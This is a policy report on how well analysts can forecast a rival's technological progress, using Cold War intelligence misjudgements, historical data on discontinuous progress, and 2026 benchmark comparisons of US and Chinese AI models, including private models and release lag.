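This is the clearest example of a hidden lead, meaning a capability that outsiders cannot test. GCHQ gained little from it, because the method needed more computing power than was practical at the time and academics reinvented it within a few years without any leak. A hidden lead in AI could also be real but short-lived.

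### Rivals who were weaker than they looked

During the Second World War, the Allies feared, with good reason, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, had stayed in the country.

In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German nuclear project remained small. The Allies became confident of this only in November 1944, when an American scientific mission captured documents in Strasbourg. The following April the mission found a German reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. The Americans had achieved one in December 1942, so the Germans were at least 28 months behind on that step.

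The misjudgement persisted at least until 2005. Steury wrote that year that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Heisenberg's reactor did not work.

The Allies had judged Germany by its talent and its head start, without evidence of the enormous factories that a bomb requires. Acting on their fear may still have been sensible, because losing that race would have been so dangerous. Forecasters need to separate the likelihood of a rival's success from the case for preparing for it, since a government can prepare for a success it thinks improbable.

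The "missile gap" was a larger numerical error. In August 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 it had satellite photographs and cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number may have been as low as four.

The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and many people took this as a forecast of how many they would build. The first Soviet missile was bulky and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders bought few and waited for a better one, while premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, whose budget depended partly on the threat, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

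In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The estimate helped to justify the invasion of Iraq, after which American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, about 11 years before the estimate.

According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the analysts had relied on the fact that Saddam Hussein had previously used such weapons, hidden them, and repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors. All of this was true, but it was evidence about his past behaviour, not his current stocks. The analysts also remembered that in 1991 inspectors had discovered Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than American intelligence had believed.

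Underestimating a rival may encourage analysts to overestimate it later. The US Air Force overestimated Soviet atomic forces weeks after the CIA had underestimated them. The mistaken belief in a missile gap followed the shock of Sputnik, and the overestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes followed the discovery in 1991 that its nuclear programme was more advanced than expected. This pattern was picked out in hindsight, but it suggests checking whether American estimates of Chinese AI became too high after DeepSeek released R1.

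### Why Sputnik was different

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 is probably the most famous technological surprise of the Cold War, but it's a poor example of an intelligence failure. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites, and in March 1957 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could do it that year. In August the Soviets announced that they had tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7, and a version of it carried Sputnik.

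The estimate was therefore about right, but most Americans had never seen it and thought of the Soviet Union as a backward country. In this report's terms, Sputnik was overlooked progress. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later.

India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so its 1998 tests were also less of a technical surprise than they seemed. Langan Riekhof and Lin include them among surprises from new capabilities, but other governments misjudged India's willingness to test more than its ability.

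### The cases compared

| Case | What observers expected | What was true | Size of the error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 | Test in August 1949 | 46 months | Wrong figure for uranium; American project as timetable |
| Soviet biological weapons | A programme of unknown size | Tens of thousands of staff | About 16 years before outsiders learned the scale | Laboratories that looked civilian |
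| Public-key cryptography | No estimate | GCHQ had a practical method in 1973 | More than 3 years | Secrecy, with no visible product |
| German atomic bomb | Germany perhaps in the lead | No working reactor in April 1945 | At least 28 months behind the Americans | Judging by talent and head start |
| Missile gap | Perhaps 500 Soviet missiles in 1961 or 1962 | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 | 20 times too high or more | Reading capacity as a plan |
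| Iraq in 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons, active nuclear work | Stockpile and nuclear programme gone since 1991 | About 11 years out of date | Judging by past behaviour |
| Sputnik | Possible in 1957 | Launch in October 1957 | None for specialists | Public and politicians unprepared |

The first three rows are underestimates and the next three are overestimates, which shows that a forecast needs room for error on both sides. The even split has no statistical meaning, because someone else could easily choose seven other cases.

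### How long the leaders stayed ahead

The size of a surprise depends on how wrong somebody's estimate was, which can differ a lot from how far one programme leads another. Sputnik came as a great shock even though the Soviet lead was short.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares countries in a table of strategically important technology races, to help judge whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest. For the best-known races between the United States and the Soviet Union, the dates of the first successes give these leads:

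| Technology | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
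| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |

The leads range from a few weeks to about four years, and they depend on how each milestone is defined. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a simpler bomb that used some fusion, and counting that test would cut the second lead to nine months. The first American in space did not go into orbit, and counting only orbital flights would lengthen the last lead to ten months. Claims that one country has "reached" a level of AI will be open to similar arguments.

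In July 1948 the CIA in effect predicted that the American lead in atomic bombs would last eight years, from the first test in mid-1945 to mid-1953. The lead lasted about half that long. The best Chinese AI models have lately trailed American ones by seven months on average, so AI resembles the space race more closely than the early nuclear race. But that average covers only models that the public can test.

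### How often technology itself jumps

The research group AI Impacts made the most systematic count of sudden technical progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020). The group wanted to know how often a technology suddenly departs from its earlier trend, as a starting point for thinking about AI.

It collected technologies that people considered revolutionary and chose measures of progress for each, such as the height of buildings or the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It then extended each earlier trend forward and worked out how many years early each new record came:

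years early = progress since the last record ÷ earlier yearly progress − years since the last record

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the record is 95 years early.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends for jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found 88, caused by 63 separate events. Only ten of those events caused a jump that was both large, meaning at least 100 years of progress, and robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out from it.

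Three of the ten were weapons (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. Weight for weight, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The R-7 missile cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

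Grace argues that the R-7 jump was predictable. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, but rockets didn't count as a way to cross the Atlantic until they had the range. A missile that can fly that far has to be extremely fast, so the record was bound to leap once a missile could make the crossing. A forecaster can look for similar thresholds in AI, where steady improvement makes little difference until a system can do a whole job.

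The frequency of large, robust jumps depends heavily on how one counts:

| Way of counting large, robust jumps | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| New data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

The yearly figure implies a 0.1% chance of such a jump in a given trend in any one year, while the figure per data point implies almost 7%, assuming five record-breaking AI models a year. The study gives no reason to prefer either figure for AI.

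Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the trends, progress sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Reasoning models would fit this pattern, since frontier AI capabilities have improved faster since they appeared.

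AI Impacts chose trends for the study that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Grace says much of the data is somewhat unreliable and many steps were judgement calls. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate was itself rising.

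The study's 10-year threshold is its biggest limitation for this subject. Neither of the two AI trends it covers had a jump that large. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard method of recognising images, was a few years ahead of its trend, and a 2008 chess program was four years ahead. AI Impacts therefore counts both trends as smooth, but a government would be badly shaken to find a rival four years further ahead than expected.

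The study also tracks the best result anyone is known to have achieved, so it leaves out any country that catches up without setting a record or makes steady progress in secret.

### Why history gives only a weak base rate

Forecasters normally start with a base rate, which is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases, before they look at the details. Nobody has a complete set of cases for surprises between rivals.

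People remember surprises better than accurate estimates. China's first atomic test in October 1964 rarely appears on lists like the one above, because US Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said publicly more than two weeks earlier that a test might be close. Suppose intelligence agencies followed 100 foreign programmes and seriously misjudged 10. If historians wrote about all 10 failures but only 10 of the 90 successes, half of the cases they covered would be failures, although the agencies had misjudged only 10% of the programmes.

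Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction by hiding some surprises. Historians would have missed GCHQ's work on cryptography if the agency had never published it. IBM researchers kept a powerful code-breaking technique secret from 1974 until academics rediscovered it more than a decade later. Other cases may never have come out, so the true rate of surprises could be higher or lower than the remembered one.

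The cases are also few, and they are not independent. Most involve American estimates of one rival, the Soviet Union, and some of the later errors may be reactions to earlier ones. A probability based on these cases should therefore be revised substantially in light of evidence about today's AI programmes.

A new AI model is also harder to detect than a nuclear test if its developer keeps it private. A nuclear explosion leaves debris that an aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, but a private model leaves nothing comparable. Its capability is also a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no result like whether a bomb explodes. For unreleased models, GCHQ's cryptography and the Soviet biological programme are probably better comparisons than the atomic bomb.

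Released models are much easier to judge than any Cold War weapon was, because outsiders can test them within days. They would find it hard to stay wrong by 46 months about a company that sells a new model every few months. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an error of that size would be more than 50 points.

The ratio of predicted to actual time may be a better guide to forecasting errors in AI than the difference in months. In July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely need another 60 months to build an atomic bomb, but it took 14. If an analyst expects a rival to need a year to match a new American model and is wrong by the same factor, the rival will match it in less than three months.

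## Measuring the visible gap between programmes

The visible gap is the distance between two countries' best publicly testable models. Analysts measure it in index points and usually convert these to months, which are easier to picture, but they can disagree widely about the conversion. In July 2026, estimates of how far China trailed the United States ranged from a few weeks to half a year.

### From points to months

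Analysts can measure the gap in months by finding when the leader first released a model that scored at least as high as the follower's and counting the months since then. Or they can divide the gap in points by the leader's yearly gain and multiply by 12, the same conversion as for a rise above trend.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In data from 1 September, it scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, higher than any other Chinese model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scores 158.6, so K3 arrived 4.4 months behind. The best American model when K3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. That is 5.2 points more than K3, which is also a gap of 4.4 months at 14 points a year.

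By 1 September the two methods gave different results, although Fable 5 and K3 still had their countries' highest scores. Division still gave 4.4 months, but date matching gave 5.9, because another month and a half had passed since March. Date matching measures how old the follower's best technology is by the leader's standards. Division measures how much the follower has to catch up, but ignores how long it has gone without improving.

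A single release can also make the two methods' estimates diverge within days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro the next day. Date matching puts V4 Pro 8.5 months behind, while division puts it 10.7 months behind. Division would have given 8.0 months if DeepSeek had released V4 Pro two days earlier, before GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

Date matching has an ambiguity of its own, because a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's models. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, deals with this by counting from both. K3 beat GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, but not GPT-5.4 Pro, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI's scores give these results for three Chinese models on the day of release:

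| Model | Score | Since an American model first beat it | Since the last American leader it beat | By division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months | 2.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 months | 10.4 months | 10.7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.3 months | 4.4 months |

R1's measured gap depends mostly on the choice of method. R1 came a month after OpenAI's o1, which scored three points higher, and four months after o1-mini, which scored three points lower. An analyst could therefore cite the same index to call R1 either a near tie or a clear second.

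The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% range for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Matching dates at each end of that range puts K3 between 2.8 and 7.1 months behind, even if the American scores are exactly right. Scores also change as more test results come in. Soon after K3's release, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first results. The later figure is 1.8 points higher, equivalent to about a month and a half.

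All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's current level. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models were about six months behind in July 2026, but would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch in April 2026. The two numbers differ because Mythos Preview was ahead of the American trend and because Chinese models were improving more slowly on this index. A planner who hears "six months behind" and expects the rival to have today's best capability in six months may be preparing too early.

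### The main estimates

Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models, which covers 2023 to the end of 2025, found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average. That average is a useful summary of the period, but the gap varied too widely for it to be a good guide to any particular month. The largest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. When the data ended, according to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

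The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), runs its own tests. It treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and 400 extra points multiply its odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Date matching with Epoch AI's scores gives almost the same lag, which is reassuring, although the two indexes use similar statistics.

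In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months. In cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it rates the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lag was therefore only four months in the field that worries governments most. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber comparison that month found a lag of four to seven months.

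The gap was much smaller on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Using that index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Coding and agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, make up 58% of the index. If its trends continued, China would be ahead in late 2027, whereas the two trend lines on Epoch AI's index never cross.

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026 and described it as largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That same month, CAISI put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind.

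Both can be right, because a small percentage gap can correspond to a long delay. K3 scored 3% lower than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, a difference equal to more than four months of progress. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI set its scale by giving two older models 130 and 150 points. If it had given them 30 and 50, the same gap between K3 and Fable 5 would be 8%.

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the American lead over China had fallen to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. It measured the lead using LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

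Less than two months later, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that gap exists because Artificial Analysis changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. The American companies had also released stronger models.

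| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best models on a broad index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Stanford, via Caixin Global | April 2026 | Top models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
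| scaling01, using Epoch AI's method | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| LiveBench, via The Business Times | October 2026 | V4.1 Flash | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months |

Most estimates that combine tests from many fields put the gap at four to eight months. For late 2026, six or seven months is a reasonable working figure, though anything from four to nine is plausible. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

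### Why the tests disagree

A developer can choose the tests that suit its model. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about two months behind the American leaders, compared with eight months in CAISI's results. The difference came from which tests each ran. DeepSeek does not seem to have exaggerated its scores, since CAISI reproduced the one score it checked.

On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. The gap was much wider on tests that developers cannot study in advance. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

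DeepSeek may have trained its model for the well-known tests, but the mathematics tests are also too easy to separate strong models, which would produce the same pattern without any special training. Private tests avoid both problems. However, they require outsiders to trust the tester, and CAISI belongs to the department that runs US export controls. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is harder to accuse of picking those that made DeepSeek look bad.

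The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Zhipu claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and even the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Distillation can also make a model look closer to the leader than it is, because the model may do well at whatever it copied and badly elsewhere. K3 came first in a public ranking for designing web pages, yet on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks. That would make sense if American safeguards left few answers about cyberattacks to copy, but Moonshot may have had other priorities.

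A model's score also depends on how testers run it. CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu supplied for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's July report and 24% in a joint British and American test published two weeks later. A three-point gap between two rival models could therefore come from set-up alone.

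Narrow tests give the least certain results. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated K3's overall cyber level from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, so the margin of error was wider for K3 than for the other models.

The testers also ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public can't use those versions, while K3 attempted everything the testers asked. For a defender worried about ordinary criminals, the relevant gap is between what K3 will do and what the American models will do for the public, and it may be smaller than the gap the testers measured.

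Finally, most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so comparing the countries is partly comparing business models. Epoch AI points out that the gap between the countries looks much like the gap between open and closed models. China would lead if only open models were counted. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba's best open Qwen3 model scored about four points higher than gpt-oss-120b, the open model that OpenAI released days later. Comparing only open Chinese models with closed American ones is skewed the other way, because it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

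None of these gaps is adjusted for cost. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But scaling01 argues that K3 needs more computation than its American rivals to reach an answer, so its score makes it look better than it is.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but it had shown its progress well before then. It published a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the first one. In late December it released V3, the base model for R1, with the technical report that gave the disputed $5.6 million training cost.

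DeepSeek's V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, two points below the best American non-reasoning model at the time. Anyone who had tested V3 could have seen that DeepSeek was nearly level with American developers on non-reasoning models. The company had also previewed a reasoning model, so a strong one was the obvious next step.

Investors took a week to react. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that point. Many investors had concluded that good AI would need fewer expensive chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The model and its paper had been public all week, so the fall reflected how quickly people noticed and interpreted R1, not any new fact about what it could do.

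R1 was still a leap for DeepSeek. Extending a straight line through the scores of its V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December gives about 134 for January. R1 scored 139.7, almost six points higher, which is roughly five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The error ranges of V3 and R1 do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise. R1 was not a leap for the world, because OpenAI had already made a similar jump with the same kind of method.

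R1 did not begin a steady catch-up either. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was seven points ahead of R1, more than twice the gap three months earlier. No Chinese model passed o3 until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months later. DeepSeek's models also lagged behind the best American ones in a 2025 US government evaluation, NIST reported.

### Kimi K3

K3 had even more public history behind it. Moonshot had released several versions of its K2 model over the previous year. In November 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date but noted that it still trailed the leading American models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out a month before K3, and software developers abroad were already using it widely.

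K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's release page for the model, compares it with Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. None of the tests covered cyber skills or advanced mathematics, the two areas where outsiders soon found K3 weak.

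K3 was released just before Xi Jinping opened China's main annual AI conference in Shanghai. The head of Arena, the company behind the web-design ranking, said it "may be the single biggest release of the year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley*. The analyst Patrick Moorhead disagreed, calling the response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one DeepSeek had caused. K3 was the most expensive Chinese model yet, but cost half as much to use as GPT-5.6 Sol.

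New Chinese models from Moonshot and Alibaba surprised Washington again. After their release, the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper.) Policymakers were asking how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

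A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their cyber tests. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, eight points above GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare American dominance, about a week after much of Washington had feared that the US had lost its lead.

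The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. K3 fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. When many models have similar scores, a small difference in score can move a model several places.

Rankings also depend on the index. On Epoch AI's scores, seven American models that were already available in July rank above K3, if each version counts as a separate model.

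### Real advances or inattention

K3 stands out less from the earlier Chinese trend than R1 did. The best Chinese score rose from 144.8 in July 2025 to 153.6 in May 2026, and extending that line gives 155.3 for mid-July 2026. K3 scored two points higher, but the predicted score is within K3's margin of error. K3 was a large step for Moonshot, whose previous best model had scored 151, but hardly a leap for China as a whole.

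The progress was genuine, though. Within a month, Alibaba and DeepSeek released models that scored within about two points of K3. DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro gained six points in under four months.

K3 also looked closer because the models American companies released were improving more slowly than usual. Between late April and 1 September, the best American score on Epoch AI's index rose by only 0.8 points, when its usual pace would have added about five. Some of the companies may have been holding stronger models back, as scaling01 suspects.

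Much of the surprise therefore came from inattention. The earlier Chinese models were public, and anyone who followed their scores would have expected something close to K3 around that time. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile", which fits both the July scare and the September ranking.

Inattention explains less of the surprise at R1. Specialists knew from DeepSeek's preview that a reasoning model was coming, but they could not tell from the trend before January how good it would be. Its quality surprised even OpenAI's staff. A government that had read every DeepSeek paper would probably still have underestimated R1 by several months.

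Americans may also have repeated the Cold War pattern of underestimating a rival and then overestimating it. In January 2025 many underestimated DeepSeek, and in July 2026 many thought the lead had shrunk to weeks when the broader measurements put it at four to five months. This is only one example, but forecasters should be cautious about early reports of parity and wait for tests that the developer did not choose.

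### How Washington perceives the gap

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, argues that perceived threat drives the American debate more than the measured gap does. Several people she met in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. On that view, a nine-month lead would allow a slowdown more than twice as long as a four-month lead would, and both figures are within the range of current estimates.

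Qian thinks people judge the threat by advantages that have little to do with frontier AI, and that they often get these wrong too:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and what Chinese developers lack is advanced chips.
- **Talent.** Famous researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
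- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so companies in both countries start by training on much the same internet.

In her view, commentators mistake China's plans for achievements and its resources for usable capability, and their fear of losing then makes them seize on any evidence that seems to confirm it. If she is right, a larger measured lead would not reassure them, and "get ahead first" could remain an argument against regulation indefinitely.

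The reaction to K3 supports her. Months of tests had shown Chinese models well behind, but one strong release was enough to start talk of a lead of only weeks. Still, officials changed their tone within days of the cyber results, so measurements have some influence, at least when they are recent and convenient.

Officials also have good reason to look beyond the visible gap, because it leaves out models that only their developers can test and gives little warning of changes in chip supply. Qian's narrower claim is that electricity, talent and data would make little difference over the months of a temporary slowdown. That claim is easier to defend, although these factors could matter more over a decade.

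Forecasting whether officials in Washington will be surprised therefore requires tracking what they believe as well as how the models score. K3 alarmed them even though it was close to the Chinese trend, while a much larger advance in a field that gets little press coverage, such as industrial robotics, might not alarm them.

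## Estimating what a rival has not shown

A public ranking covers only the models that developers have released. Every leading laboratory also has newer models that outsiders can't test, so forecasters have to estimate how far ahead of the public ones they are. A government could also have an entire programme that nobody abroad has noticed, and outside evidence can only raise or lower the probability that one exists.

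### How long models stay private

Release lag is how long a model exists inside a developer before its public release or disclosure. Outsiders rarely learn when a model first existed, but several dates from 2026 give a minimum for the lag.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, had evaluated an early version in March. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, which had to wait until June for Fable 5, at least two months after METR's evaluation.

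On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's most serious level of cyber risk, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Selected organisations began getting access on 3 September, almost four weeks later.

OpenAI also had a mathematics model that nobody outside the company could use. In September it announced a result from the model on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 of the model's manuscripts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians could therefore verify what the model had achieved, but not how often it had failed or what else it could do.

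All these lags are minimums, because each model existed for some time before anyone mentioned it. The average of the known lags is also too low, because it leaves out models that never appear. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal safety tests.

Release lag changes what the visible gap means:

true gap = visible gap + leader's lag − follower's lag

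Suppose Chinese models come out six months after equally capable American ones. If American laboratories hold their models for three months before release and Chinese laboratories hold theirs for one, the true gap is eight months. If Chinese laboratories instead hold theirs for five months, the true gap is four. Chinese laboratories would have secretly caught up only if they held their models for six months longer than the Americans did.

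In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a lag of this kind between two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, and its rival sees the result only after a fixed lag. A firm that speeds up from a slower common pace gains ground for the whole lag before its rival can respond. If the common pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, a firm that switches to full speed builds a hidden lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. Real developers can also choose their lag, and may lengthen it when they have most to hide.

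Few dates of this kind are known for Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model two months before releasing R1, which suggests it was not trying to hide its progress. Some Americans suspect that Chinese laboratories keep other work private. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China, said he assumes that "their best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks.

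Kuiken's assumption may be prudent for a defence planner, but neither man offered a date or a measurement. The date when a new model's training data ends gives a rough indication of how long the developer held it back. A model held for a year after training would lack information about that year's events, unless the developer had added newer material. This check cannot detect a model that is still private.

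China's apparent lag could also grow. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* presents scenarios for how Beijing might handle a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. In one, Zhipu AI releases a powerful model openly, and the government then starts examining the cyber capabilities of every later model before release. In another, a senior official hints that developers should share breakthrough models with important organisations first, as Anthropic did. Under either policy, Chinese models would reach the public later, so the visible gap would widen even if Chinese research had not slowed.

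### Mythos Preview seen from abroad

Other governments had to judge Mythos Preview largely from what Anthropic and a few testers told them, and even the testers could not say how large an advance it was. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but its tests are unreliable beyond that length. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, had managed about 12 hours. If this length doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the trend alone would have reached about 17 hours by April. METR's result therefore fits both ordinary progress and a large leap.

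In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Mythos was one reason. Another was that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies had expected, officials told Axios. The alliance sensibly advised company boards, which can't test the threat themselves, to make sure that their defences would work in a real incident.

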